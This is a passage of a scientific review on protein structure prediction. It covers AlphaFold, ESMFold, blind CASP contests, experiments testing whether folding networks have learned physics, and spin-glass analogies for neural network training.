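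Training took about eleven days on 128 processor cores. The network has roughly 93 million weights, while AWSEM has about 630 contact energies. A network this flexible could in principle have memorized its training set, so the blind results matter a great deal.

In the 2020 contest, the median error in AlphaFold 2's backbones was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best group's was 2.8 ångströms. This measure leaves out the worst 5% of residues in each protein. Bouatta and colleagues give AlphaFold 2 a median of about 1.6 ångströms, probably because they count every residue. AlphaFold 2 scored below 70 on only five of about 100 targets. Three of these were parts of larger complexes, and experimenters had solved the other two by nuclear magnetic resonance, which tends to give less precise structures.

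The result also held outside the contest. On 3,144 chains that were newer than the training data and had no close relative in it, the median error was 1.46 ångströms, again excluding the worst 5%.

David Baker's group soon came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy with a different network, RoseTTAFold, which processes the sequence, the distances and the coordinates in three parallel tracks. RoseTTAFold was not an independent discovery, because the group had seen DeepMind's presentation and borrowed related ideas, as *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* acknowledges. But its performance suggests that the success did not depend on one peculiar detail of AlphaFold 2.

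### ESMFold and AlphaFold 3

ESMFold, which researchers at Meta released in 2022, does not use an alignment. Its main component is a protein language model, a network trained on tens of millions of sequences to fill in hidden amino acids. To do that well, the network has to store in its weights much of what an alignment would show about a protein's relatives. A simplified version of AlphaFold 2's trunk and a structure module then turn the language model's activations into coordinates.

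Skipping the database search makes ESMFold much faster, and Meta used it to predict more than 600 million structures. But it is less accurate than AlphaFold 2, with an average TM-score (a measure of overall similarity from 0 to 1) of 0.68 against 0.85 on the 2020 contest's proteins. Using a language model also doesn't remove the need for related sequences, because ESMFold does best on protein families that were well represented in its training data. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes a successor, ESMFold2, and the open atlas of predicted structures made with it.

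AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published in 2024, also handles DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. These don't have a protein's backbone, so AlphaFold 3 replaces the rigid triangles with a diffusion model. During training, random noise of size σ moves the atoms of a known structure from x to x + σε, and the network learns to recover x. To make a prediction, the model starts with atoms in random positions and removes the noise over many steps. AlphaFold 3 relies less on the alignment than AlphaFold 2 did and does most of its processing in the pair representation.

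A diffusion model gives a different sample each time, which is useful when a molecule might bind in several ways. But it can produce orderly-looking structure where a protein has none. DeepMind reduced this problem by adding AlphaFold 2's predictions to the training data, because they show disordered stretches as long, loose ribbons.

AlphaFold 3 is only slightly more accurate than AlphaFold 2 for single proteins. *Boosting AlphaFold protein tertiary structure prediction through MSA engineering* reports average scores of 82.5 for AlphaFold 2 and 83.8 for AlphaFold 3 on 12 single-chain targets from 2024. For protein complexes, *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (Elofsson, 2025) reports that AlphaFold 3 had a slight advantage, which disappeared when AlphaFold 2 generated a very large number of candidate structures.

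### Prediction in late 2026

By 2024, predicting the structure of a single protein was no longer very difficult. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, found that at least one group predicted the fold correctly for every target. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, think that for most proteins, predictions already agree with experiment as closely as experimental error allows. The leading groups mostly ran AlphaFold 2 or 3 with better alignments, more samples or a better choice of which part of the sequence to model.

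The organisers made the 2026 round, CASP17, harder on purpose, telling experimenters that a protein AlphaFold 3 could model well was probably not difficult enough. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a story for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first for single proteins and in several other categories. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several predictors in parallel and picks the best candidate. The story draws on the winning side's account and gives ranks without scores, so we cannot use it to measure how much accuracy has improved since 2024.

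AlphaFold 3's competitors include the Boltz and Chai families and Isomorphic Labs' IsoDDE. In November 2026 the start-up SimpleX released Tetra-1, a language model that generates protein structures as part of its chain of reasoning. According to 机器之心's *语言模型推理折叠蛋白质？* (2026), Tetra-1 beat AlphaFold 3 and IsoDDE on proteins unlike any known structure. That article is promotional, and a blind contest would be a better test.

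### What made it possible, and where it still fails

Researchers predicting the structures of single proteins had a large archive of measured structures, families of related sequences, a precisely defined target, and blind tests. Current methods tend to do badly where one of these is missing.

Like a protein, RNA is a chain that folds, and groups have tried the same deep learning methods on it. In 2024, almost all predictions for RNA were poor unless a related structure was known, and deep learning did no better than older methods. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is probably the shortage of examples, since the PDB released just 116 RNA-only structures that year. The units of RNA also interact differently from those of proteins, so predicting its structure may be inherently harder.

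The related sequences in an alignment are products of evolution, and each is in effect the result of an experiment on which changes the fold can tolerate. AlphaFold 2's accuracy falls sharply when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, while going beyond 100 helps little. When Jumper and colleagues removed both databases of sequences from environmental samples, the average score on the 2020 targets fell by 6.1 points. Most proteins' scores hardly changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points. AlphaFold can predict a small fraction of natural proteins well without an alignment.

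Predictions of how antibodies bind show the same dependence on evolution. An antibody and the molecule it binds have usually not evolved together, so there are no correlated changes to show where they touch. In 2024 the group that did best on these complexes combined AlphaFold with a physics-based docking program, but still scored poorly on three of the eight targets.

A target is precise when each input has one right answer and everyone agrees how to measure a prediction's distance from it. Protein structure prediction has such a target only because natural sequences, unlike most random ones, reliably fold to a single structure.

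Some natural proteins don't meet this condition either. In 2022, Devlina Chakravarty and Lauren Porter tested AlphaFold 2 on 98 proteins that switch between two folds, and 94% of its predictions matched one fold but not the other. The 2024 contest included ten targets with several distinct conformations. The assessors counted five partial successes, but only one gave an accurate structure for a previously unknown state.

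Disordered proteins have no single structure, so a prediction has to give a population of conformations and how common each one is. In 2024, groups tried this for two versions of a flexible linker only six residues long. None of the 35 submissions came close to matching both kinds of experimental data.

Changing a protein's sequence can also change its structure in a way that the family of natural sequences doesn't reveal. One target in 2024 was a piece of a viral protein that ended partway through a domain. Most groups predicted a long helix, but in the experiment the leftover part of that domain folded back and joined a sheet. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the cut caused this rearrangement, and that current methods don't adequately account for such cuts.

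These conditions were necessary but not enough. The PDB and the sequence databases grew only modestly between 2018 and 2020, yet the median score on hard targets rose from 58.9 to 87. Most of that rise must have come from the new network and the way DeepMind trained it.

Blind testing made such a rise believable, because tests on known proteins leave many ways to do too well by accident, such as choosing the best moment of a simulation after seeing the answer. The same problem now arises with general-purpose AI systems. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng and coworkers (2026) asked 12 coding agents to predict targets from the 2024 contest without any specialized neural network. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 56.9 with access to databases of sequences and structures, and 24.1 without it. It came near AlphaFold 3 when a close template existed, but when a search found none, agents averaged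 less than half of AlphaFold 3's score. This pattern resembles that of old-fashioned homology modelling.

The measured structures for the 2024 targets are now public, so a model's training data could include some of them. Ouyang argues in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* that general models rely on memory for this task. The low score without databases suggests that they have not memorized most of the 2024 structures, but ruling out recall altogether would require testing them on proteins whose structures are still unpublished.

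## Has AlphaFold learned how proteins fold, and does it explain folding?

AlphaFold predicts a protein's native structure without simulating how the chain reaches it. It may still have learned some physics, since a network that can score how well a conformation fits a sequence has something close to an energy function. Or it may mostly match new sequences to structures stored in its weights during training. Researchers have tested both possibilities, first by changing AlphaFold's inputs and more recently by altering the activations and weights of folding models.

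### Ranking structures without an alignment

Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) proposed in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* that AlphaFold 2 has learned an energy function that can rank conformations, and that it needs the sequence alignment mainly to search for the best one. On this view, the network uses coevolution to get close to the right conformation, and its later layers then adjust the structure to lower its learned energy.

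To test the idea, they gave AlphaFold a protein's sequence without any related sequences and put a candidate structure, or decoy, in the slot meant for templates. They blanked out the decoy's sequence and nearly all of its side chains, leaving little more than the shape of the backbone. They scored each decoy by multiplying AlphaFold's two measures of confidence in its output by the similarity between that output and the decoy, so the score drops when AlphaFold builds a different structure.

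They compared this score with the energy function of the program Rosetta and with DeepAccNet, a neural network for judging structures, on 133 proteins with thousands of decoys each:

| Ranking method | Average rank correlation with true quality | Average TM-score of the top choice |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, no alignment | 0.925 | 0.933 |
| DeepAccNet | 0.831 | 0.917 |
| Rosetta energy function | 0.760 | 0.901 |

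Simple recall is an unlikely explanation. Without an alignment or a decoy, AlphaFold predicted these proteins with an average TM-score of only 0.408, so it could not get most of the structures from the sequence alone. The ranking score also beat every ranking method in the 2020 CASP contest, whose targets were newer than AlphaFold's training data.

Roney and Ovchinnikov also tried to replace the alignment with a different search. One copy of AlphaFold generated structures, a second copy scored them, and gradient ascent adjusted the first copy's input to raise the score. This improved the prediction substantially for 50 of 123 proteins, but the search sometimes got stuck at poor structures. One would expect this if AlphaFold ranks structures well and the hard part is finding good ones.

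Nourmohammad, Pun and Visani, in *Machine-Learning Model Reveals Protein-Folding Physics*, suggested that AlphaFold might therefore help us understand the physical principles of folding. But Roney and Ovchinnikov use "energy" loosely, for any function that has its optimum near the native structure and roughly follows how likely a conformation is, and it has no physical units. When they optimized sequences to fit a given backbone, the new sequences scored higher than the natural ones. The new proteins might be more stable, as redesigned proteins often are, or the optimizer might have exploited errors in the scoring function. We cannot determine which from the scores alone.

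### Does AlphaFold build proteins in the right order?

An energy function that ranks finished structures well may still be inaccurate for the partly folded conformations that determine a protein's folding pathway. Chang and Perez (2024), in *AlphaFold2 knows some protein folding principles*, looked for such conformations by running AlphaFold 2 without an alignment and using each predicted structure as the template for the next prediction. They studied six small proteins whose folding was already well known: proteins G and L, a mutant of each, ubiquitin and an SH3 domain.

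The order in which parts appeared agreed well with experiments and simulations. Protein G first formed the hairpin (two neighbouring strands joined by a turn) at the end of its chain, while protein L first formed the one at the beginning. In SH3 the three central strands formed before the two end strands, as in the Gō model and the mutation data. Helices were an exception. AlphaFold usually formed them early, whereas in physical simulations most became stable only after packing against the rest of the protein.

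Across the six proteins, contacts between nearby residues tended to form before contacts between distant ones. A network could reproduce this pattern without having learned how proteins fold, because local structure is easier to predict and the native shape largely determines the folding route. Proteins G and L are better evidence because they have the same overall shape but fold in different orders. AlphaFold reproduced that difference and the change of order in the protein G mutant.

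A larger study found much less agreement. In *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022) compared the intermediate steps of eight prediction programs with experiments on 170 proteins, of which 90 fold in a single step and 80 pass through an intermediate. They checked whether each protein's native contacts appeared all at once or in separate bursts during a program's prediction.

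Averaged over the two classes, AlphaFold 2 classified about 61% of the proteins correctly, as did RoseTTAFold, the best of the other programs. A formula that used only chain length reached 66% on the same measure. With 170 proteins, the five-point gap could easily be chance, but the programs did no better than the formula. More accurate structures did not bring better folding predictions either. EVfold, which gets its contacts from a Potts model, had the least accurate structures of the five programs that the study sampled most heavily, yet it ranked second among them at classifying the proteins. For most programs, the steps also showed no relation to measured folding rates, and the intermediates matched hydrogen exchange data about as well as expected by chance.

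For AlphaFold, Outeiral and colleagues analysed runs that DeepMind had made for them with the alignment. The alignment supplies information about contacts all over the protein at once, so nothing requires the network to build the structure in a physical order. Chang and Perez withheld that information, but they examined only six well-known proteins. For each protein, they presented the series of predictions that reached the native structure with the least recycling, which gave them some freedom in what to compare. Testing their method on all 170 proteins would be more informative than either study.

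*Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* suggests how AlphaFold could be good at ranking but poor at predicting pathways. It found that AlphaFold's scores correlate with how strongly various proteins bind to a protein called LC8, but concluded that the learned energy function probably resembles the natural one only near its minima. This is consistent with the training data, because the Protein Data Bank contains native structures, which lie at minima, whereas a folding rate depends on the top of the barrier. Experiments have produced hardly any three-dimensional structures of folding intermediates, as *Unavailability of experimental 3D structural data on protein folding dynamics* points out, so a network had little to learn from.

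### Proteins with two folds

Fold-switching proteins allow a test near the minima, because each has two native structures. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, tested 92 of these proteins, all of which probably had both structures in AlphaFold 2's training set. They generated more than 280,000 predictions with several versions of AlphaFold and two methods designed to produce more varied structures. These predictions included both folds for only 32 of the 92 proteins.

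Missing information does not explain most of the failures. An earlier analysis had found coevolution signals for both folds in the alignments of 56 of these proteins, but AlphaFold 2 still missed a fold in 35 of them. Chakravarty and colleagues also used Roney and Ovchinnikov's approach to predict which of the two folds was more stable. The predictions were right half the time, the same as guessing.

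AlphaFold's predictions for the bacterial protein RfaH suggest that it memorizes some structures. One end of RfaH forms a bundle of helices when it rests against the rest of the protein, but folds into a sheet on its own. Given only the sequence of that end, with no alignment and no recycling, AlphaFold predicted the helical bundle in all 25 attempts. A tendency to predict helices too readily might explain this case, but AlphaFold also predicted the sheet of a related protein, NusG, from the sequence alone, and the paired form of the immune protein XCL1, which none of the methods had inferred from coevolution.

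An energy function can itself store memorized structures, though. Friedrichs and Wolynes introduced one in 1989 that was made of stored structures, each of which created its own funnel. AlphaFold's learned function might likewise have a deep minimum at every structure it was trained on. It is more useful to ask whether the function also has minima at the correct structures for proteins outside its training set.

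For ordinary proteins it often does, as the blind contests showed. AlphaFold did poorly on fold switchers, finding the second fold for one of seven proteins outside its training data. But five of the seven were relatives of RfaH, so the seven are not independent tests, and another sampling method has since found the missing fold of one of the other two. The failure to pick the more stable fold counts less against AlphaFold, because a protein can switch between two folds only if their free energies are close. Ranking them therefore takes much more precision than telling a native structure from a typical decoy.

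### Mutations that should destroy the fold

If AlphaFold has learned how sequence determines stability, enough destabilizing mutations should change its predictions. Landscape theory gives a rough idea of how many a protein can tolerate. In the earlier example of a 60-residue chain, the native structure was only about 11% deeper than the deepest random trap. If mutations reduced the native structure's energy gap by more than a tenth without changing the traps' energies, the native structure would no longer have the lowest energy.

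In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) mutated 200 proteins and gave the new sequences to AlphaFold 3. They chose disruptive changes, such as replacing a small water-avoiding residue with a large water-attracting one, and favoured the middle of the sequence, which is more likely to lie in the protein's core. With 40% of the residues changed, the predictions for single-chain proteins still had, on average, the same overall fold. Most also kept their fold when 10% of the residues were deleted. Predicted contacts between chains were more sensitive, and with 20% of the residues changed, about half of the interfaces no longer matched the original prediction.

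AlphaFold's confidence also fell slowly. With 20% of the sequence mutated, its average score was still above 0.6, the usual threshold for a reliable prediction. For single-chain proteins, confidence correlated modestly (0.39) with the protein's structural similarity to its closest match in the older part of the Protein Data Bank.

Nobody made the mutated proteins, so we don't know which ones would keep their fold. Some could well do so, but it is very unlikely that most of 200 natural proteins would keep their fold after 40% of their residues were deliberately disrupted.

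Feldman and colleagues think AlphaFold may rely heavily on remembered structures. This doesn't fit well with one of their results, that mutations changed the predictions no more for proteins with no similar sequence in the training set than for the others. They also mention that the alignment may compensate for changes in the sequence, in which case AlphaFold would be predicting the structure of the protein's family more than that of the particular sequence. Predictions from ESMFold, which uses no alignment, changed much more. In one example with 40% of residues mutated, the TM-score to the original prediction was 0.75 for AlphaFold 3 and 0.29 for ESMFold. This difference suggests that the alignment accounts for part of the effect, though ESMFold's new structures may not be right.

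In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) found something similar for binding sites. They took an enzyme that binds the small molecule ATP and replaced the residues of the binding site with glycine, which has almost no side chain, or with bulky phenylalanine, which should fill the pocket. AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs still tended to put ATP in its old place. The alignment explains this failure less fully, because a model that had learned basic physics should at least avoid putting two groups of atoms in the same space.

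All of these tests examine only the network's inputs and outputs. *Starting at Go* notes that engineers know AlphaFold's internal structure completely, unlike that of a brain, but that how it works is still a scientific problem in its own right.

### Chemistry first, geometry later

In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) ran the same experiments inside three predictors: ESMFold, OpenFold (an open reimplementation of AlphaFold 2) and Boltz-1 (a model in the style of AlphaFold 3). Each predictor has one table of activations for residues and another for pairs of residues, and refines both through 48 successive blocks. Lu and colleagues wanted to find which blocks determine whether the network predicts a helix or a hairpin for a stretch of chain.

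Their main method, activation patching, copies activations from the network's run on one protein into its run on another. They took 200 target proteins, found a helix or hairpin in each, and matched each target with donor proteins that had the other shape. In about 10,000 trials, they replaced the target's activations over a region of 15 to 20 residues with the donor's. When they patched both tables in all 48 blocks, the target took the donor's shape in about 40% of trials.

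For these roughly 4,000 successes, they replaced one table in one block at a time to find out which blocks mattered. In ESMFold and OpenFold, changes to the residue table worked best in the early blocks, and changes to the pair table worked only in later blocks. In Boltz-1, the early stage took place mostly in the part that processes the alignment, and pair changes worked in nearly all the blocks after that.

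Lu and colleagues next traced the switch to a step in every block of ESMFold that updates the pair table from the residue table. After they patched the residue table in the first block, the pair table came to resemble the donor's within about ten blocks. When they turned that step off in the early blocks, the resemblance never developed and hairpins almost never formed. Turning it off after block 12 made no difference, because by then the pair table already held the information.

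To find out what kind of information moves across, they looked for a direction in the activations that represents electric charge:

v = (average for positive residues − average for negative residues) / length of that difference

They then took two neighbouring helices and shifted the activations s of their residues in opposite directions, without changing the sequence:

s → s + αv on the first helix, and s → s − αv on the second

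In all three models, this could turn the pair of helices into a hairpin, and it worked best in the early blocks. Giving both strands of an existing hairpin the same charge pushed them about 10 ångströms further apart in ESMFold. Random shifts of the same size had weaker effects. Shifting along a similar direction for water-avoidance turned the water-avoiding side of a helix outward.

In the late blocks, the pair table works much like a map of distances. A linear function of a pair's activations predicts the distance between the two residues with an R² of about 0.9. Shifting the activations toward shorter distances also produced hairpins, though this took a shift of 20 standard deviations, compared with three for charge.

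This is the best evidence so far that folding models use chemical properties to predict structure, since changing the internal signal for charge changes the shape in the expected direction. It does not show that they represent a force. Opposite charges facing each other across the strands stabilize real hairpins, so a network could learn the pattern from known structures and respond the same way. The two stages are also stages of the network's computation. A real chain has both its charges and a shape throughout folding, and nothing in the experiments connects block 10 to an early moment in that process.

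Lu and colleagues also found that the three models organize their pair tables in similar ways. After a linear conversion, patches from OpenFold worked in ESMFold up to 15% of the time and patches from Boltz-1 up to 10%, compared with 22% for ESMFold's own. They describe this as convergence, but it may partly reflect shared design and training data, because ESMFold's blocks are a simplified version of AlphaFold 2's and all three models learned from the Protein Data Bank.

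In *Structure, Not Sequence* (October 2026), Liu, Fan and colleagues reached a compatible result by another method. They trained sparse autoencoders on five of ESMFold's blocks. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, here 16 out of several thousand. A language model labelled 8,567 of the features based on where they were active. Of the pair features, 91% described geometry, such as contacts or paired strands, compared with 57% of the residue features.

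They also measured what these blocks add to the protein language model that feeds them. A classifier that used only the language model's activations scored 0.64 at detecting which residues touch, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the features from ESMFold's blocks raised the score to 0.95. The score for detecting whether a residue is buried inside the protein stayed at 0.83. So the blocks mainly add information about relations between residues.

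Liu and colleagues then traced which features influence which later ones, and judged that known biochemistry supports about 73% of the links. Their standard for support looks lenient, since they accepted a link from exposed acidic residues to long-range proximity on the grounds that acidic residues tend to be exposed and exposed residues tend to pair. The direct test gave more modest support. Removing an upstream feature changed the linked later feature 1.42 times as much as a comparable change elsewhere did. The map is probably a reasonable guide to where ESMFold processes geometry, but not yet a reliable account of how it uses chemistry.

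In *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes*, Mehta (2026) altered the weights instead of the activations. He slightly blurred them and shrank them by about a quarter, starting with the first block and including more blocks in each run. Ubiquitin's predicted structure lost its contacts in the order of their known stability, least stable first. The same fragile group of contacts broke first in all 84 settings where the comparison was possible. Random noise of the same strength produced broken chains or erratic results.

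This is an intriguing result from one independent researcher, but it rests on a single protein. Mehta tested only two others. The second fold of KaiB never appeared, and five versions of AlphaFold gave five different results for the disordered protein α-synuclein. More than 99% of the change to the weights, measured by its squared size, was plain shrinking, so it is unclear how much the blurring contributes. The order might also reflect how strongly the alignment supports each contact, rather than any knowledge of stability. Repeating the experiment on a few dozen proteins with known stabilities would help settle this.

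### Does a reliable prediction solve the problem?

After the 2020 contest, the CASP organizers announced that DeepMind had "solved" the protein folding problem, as Bouatta and colleagues report. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, told *Nature* that "in some sense the problem is solved". The argument for this view is that CASP had asked for a way to compute a protein's structure from its sequence about as accurately as experiments measure it, and AlphaFold did so for most single proteins. A biologist who needs a structure has no reason to care how the program found it.

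According to Chemistry World's *Exploring AlphaFold's knowledge of energy landscapes*, critics replied that AlphaFold had sidestepped the question by learning associations between sequences and known structures. Chen and colleagues agree with scientists who think a solution must predict structures from the underlying physics and chemistry. They compare AlphaFold to Mendeleev's periodic table, which captured the pattern of the elements long before quantum mechanics explained it. They argue that science usually moves from observations to patterns and then to theory, as it did from Tycho Brahe's measurements to Kepler's laws and then to Newton's. In their view, AlphaFold belongs to the pattern stage, and they expect a physical theory to follow.

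Much of this dispute is about which question "the folding problem" refers to. Moult is right about prediction, at least for single proteins with one fold, and Chen and colleagues are right that a list of final structures does not reveal the mechanism. Their historical comparison with Kepler's laws and the periodic table fits less well. Those could guide later theorists because they are short enough for a person to read and reason with, while AlphaFold 2 has about 93 million weights. Much of the theory of protein folding also came before the pattern. More than thirty years before AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures, energy landscape theory explained why proteins can fold at all.

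Astronomy also provides a direct test of whether a model that predicts accurately has learned the underlying law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' future positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to output the force on a planet, and searched for the formula that best fit its outputs. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The formula they recovered looked nothing like this, and it changed when they used a different sample of solar systems.

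The network could predict orbits without Newton's law because a planet keeps returning to nearly the same ellipse, and one can extend an ellipse without knowing about forces. Similarly, a network may be able to predict a protein's native structure from patterns in related sequences and known structures, without calculating the forces that fold the chain. The orbit experiment shows that accuracy on the training task is poor evidence of whether a model has learned the underlying physics. It doesn't prove that AlphaFold lacks physics, and the charge experiments suggest that folding models have learned at least some relevant chemistry. A test for physics has to involve predicting something that the training task didn't require, such as a force, a folding route or the effect of a drastic mutation, and AlphaFold's record on such tests is mixed at best.

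### What landscape theory adds to AlphaFold

AlphaFold has removed one of landscape theory's main practical limits. Contact order, Gō models and frustration surveys all require a known native structure, which until recently was available for only a small fraction of proteins. Researchers can now start from a predicted structure. The contact order of AlphaFold's final structure is probably a better guide to how fast a small protein folds than AlphaFold's intermediate steps, because those steps were only weakly related to measured rates.

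The theory can also help AlphaFold predict how proteins move. Frustrated contacts often occur where a protein changes shape to do its job. In *Predicting protein conformational motions using energetic frustration analysis and AlphaFold2* (2024), Guan, Tang, Wolynes and colleagues calculated frustration from a protein's native structure, then gradually strengthened the frustrated features in the alignment they gave to AlphaFold. The predictions shifted from the native structure through intermediate structures toward alternative ones. For adenylate kinase, an enzyme that opens and closes as it works, the predicted motion agreed with experiments and simulations.

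The method also found alternative conformations of KaiB and of a sugar-binding protein. KaiB is a weak test because Chakravarty and colleagues could reproduce other groups' successful KaiB predictions from single sequences. This suggests that AlphaFold may have memorised both folds. All three proteins had known alternative structures, so a blind test would be more convincing. Wolynes argued more broadly in Technology Networks' *Improving AlphaFold2 by Teaching It To Focus on Energetic Frustration* that researchers should not abandon physics-based methods in favour of learning from data without any theory.

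Other groups have trained networks to predict a whole population of conformations. The best known is BioEmu, which Lewis, Hempel and colleagues at Microsoft described in *Scalable emulation of protein equilibrium ensembles with generative deep learning* (2025). It is a diffusion model that learned from known structures, more than 200 milliseconds of simulated protein motion, and laboratory measurements of stability. It can generate thousands of conformations per hour on one graphics processor, in roughly the proportions in which they should occur. A protein's stability then follows from the fractions of folded and unfolded samples:

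ΔG = k_BT ln(p_folded / p_unfolded)

BioEmu's free energies are typically within about 1 kcal/mol of the reference values, which is good by the standards of the field. But at room temperature, an error of 1 kcal/mol changes the predicted ratio of folded to unfolded molecules by a factor of about five. For a protein with 160 folded molecules for every unfolded one, BioEmu could predict anything from about 30 to about 850.

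Folding rates are harder, because the samples are independent of one another and contain no record of time. Landscape theory suggests how to get part of the way. If one sorts the samples by Q, the fraction of native contacts, their frequencies give the free energy profile directly:

F(Q) = −k_BT ln P(Q) + constant

The height of the barrier in this profile largely determines how fast the protein folds. But conformations at the top of the barrier are rare, both in the samples and in the simulations that BioEmu learned from, so the profile is least certain there. The folding rate also depends on how quickly the chain moves along Q. In landscape theory, that speed depends on the roughness of the landscape, which independent snapshots do not measure.

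## What in a trained neural network corresponds to a protein and its fold?

Neural networks can be compared to proteins in two ways. Training can be compared to folding, because the weights start out random, like an unfolded chain, and settle into values with a low loss. Working out what a trained network does can be compared to predicting a protein's structure from its sequence, because we know the weights and want to know what they produce.

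| | Training as folding | Interpretation as structure prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | Training data, architecture and random seed | Finished weights |
| Conformation or structure | Weights | Mechanism or behaviour |
| Energy | Loss | No obvious counterpart |
| Closest protein research | Energy landscape theory | AlphaFold |

The weights correspond to a protein's conformation in the comparison about training, but to its sequence in the comparison about interpreting a finished network. Evidence for one comparison therefore does not support the other. For example, if gradient descent followed a funnel, that would not help anyone interpret the finished network.

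The random seed determines a network's starting weights, so it is more like a protein chain's initial conformation than its sequence. Even this comparison fits badly, because a small protein reaches the same native structure from almost any unfolded conformation, while different seeds usually lead to different final weights.

Training raises a version of Levinthal's question. Even if each of AlphaFold 2's 93 million weights could take only two values, the number of possible settings would have about 28 million digits, yet training found a good one in eleven days. In a 2018 abstract, researchers at PNNL, a US government laboratory, also compared training with protein folding and spin glasses, and suggested that some mechanism confines each system to a small part of its possible states.

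Gradient descent explains part of this, because it gets feedback on every weight, like the 100 switches that each have their own light. But weights affect one another, as residues do, so training could still end in a bad local minimum, where the loss is high but any small change to the weights raises it.

### Spin glass models of the loss

Small networks in the late 1980s and early 1990s often trained unreliably. Researchers later noticed that large networks reached much the same performance every time, even though they seemed to have many local minima. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014) tried to explain this with a spin glass model in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*.

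They started from a network whose units replace negative values with zero. One can write its output as a sum over all paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes its input times the product of the weights along it, or nothing if some unit on the path is off. They then assumed that every path has its own independent random input, that all paths are equally likely to be on, that most weights are redundant, and that the remaining Λ distinct weights are spread evenly over the network. With the sum of squared weights fixed at Λ, the loss of a network with H layers of weights becomes, apart from constants,

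L(w) = Λ^(−(H−1)/2) Σ X_(i₁…i_H) w_(i₁) ⋯ w_(i_H)

where the X's are independent Gaussian random numbers. This is the energy of a known spin glass, with weights in place of spins.

Mathematicians had already worked out where the critical points of this function lie, meaning the points where the gradient is zero. When Λ is large, nearly all critical points with a loss above −E_∞Λ are saddles, from which the loss still falls in many directions. The threshold is

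E_∞ = 2√((H−1)/H)

The local minima all lie in a narrow band below it. For H = 3, the band runs from −1.633Λ down to about −1.657Λ, so the worst local minimum is only about 1.5% shallower than the best.

To compare this with real networks, Choromanska and colleagues trained 1,000 small networks at each of five sizes, from 25 to 500 hidden units, on shrunken images of handwritten digits. Final losses varied less between runs in larger networks, as in spin glass simulations. The correlation between loss on the training images and loss on new images also fell, from 0.76 in the smallest networks to 0.41 in the largest. They concluded that seeking the lowest possible loss is pointless in practice and often leads to overfitting, where a network fits its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones.

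This model corresponds to a random chain. A natural protein in the earlier 60-residue example has a native structure about 11% deeper than its best trap, whereas no minimum of the three-layer spin glass stands out by more than 1.5%. A random chain is useless to a cell, but a network does not need one outstanding minimum, because any of the low ones works well enough. The spin glass model therefore explains successful training without assuming anything like minimal frustration.

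Becker, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *Geometry of energy landscapes and the optimizability of deep neural networks*, used the same model to study depth. For H above 2, they counted

N = [(H−1)^Λ − 1] / (H−2)

critical points. If the total number of weights stays fixed, Λ shrinks as layers are added. With 400 weights, the formula gives about 21,000 critical points for three layers, more than 500,000 for six and about 44,000 for twenty. They also found that the deepest minima are the narrowest, though less so in deep networks. Many clusters of atoms show the reverse pattern, with deeper minima that are also wider and hence easier to find.

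The assumptions are the weak point, and Choromanska and colleagues themselves called them "possibly unrealistic". In a real network, one input feeds many paths. Becker and colleagues also assumed that the correct answers are random and unrelated to the inputs, so their model network can learn nothing that carries over to new examples. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, write that the assumptions remain unverified for practical architectures.

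*The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) extended the model to networks with connections that skip layers. In *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (2020), Baskerville, Keating and colleagues removed the restriction to one type of unit and reported strengths and weaknesses of the approach. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), more recent work no longer tries to derive a network's loss from a spin glass, and instead uses functions like those of spin glasses as a simple setting for studying gradient descent. The idea that bad local minima are rare in large networks has lasted better than the derivation.

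### Martin's funnel

Charles Martin, a machine learning consultant who had worked in quantum chemistry, proposed a closer analogy with proteins in a 2015 blog post. He suggested that deep networks resemble a minimally frustrated spin glass, with a funnel-shaped landscape. One could think of frustration in training as conflict between examples, where changing the weights to reduce the error on one example increases it on another. These conflicts should be milder when the data follow consistent rules than when the answers are random.

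In a later piece, *Why Does Deep Learning Not Have a Local Minimum?*, Martin doubted that the spin glass results were the full explanation and pointed to Peter Wolynes's work on glasses. He conjectured that a network trained for too long has an entropy crisis, like a chain of amino acids at its glass temperature. It would run out of alternative arrangements and end up in a sharp, narrow valley, where it would overfit.

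The conjecture about overtraining is fairly specific, but the funnel is not. The piece gives no estimate of a ratio like T_f/T_g for any network. A funnel also needs a measure of progress such as Q, the fraction of native contacts, and Q makes sense only when there is a single target.

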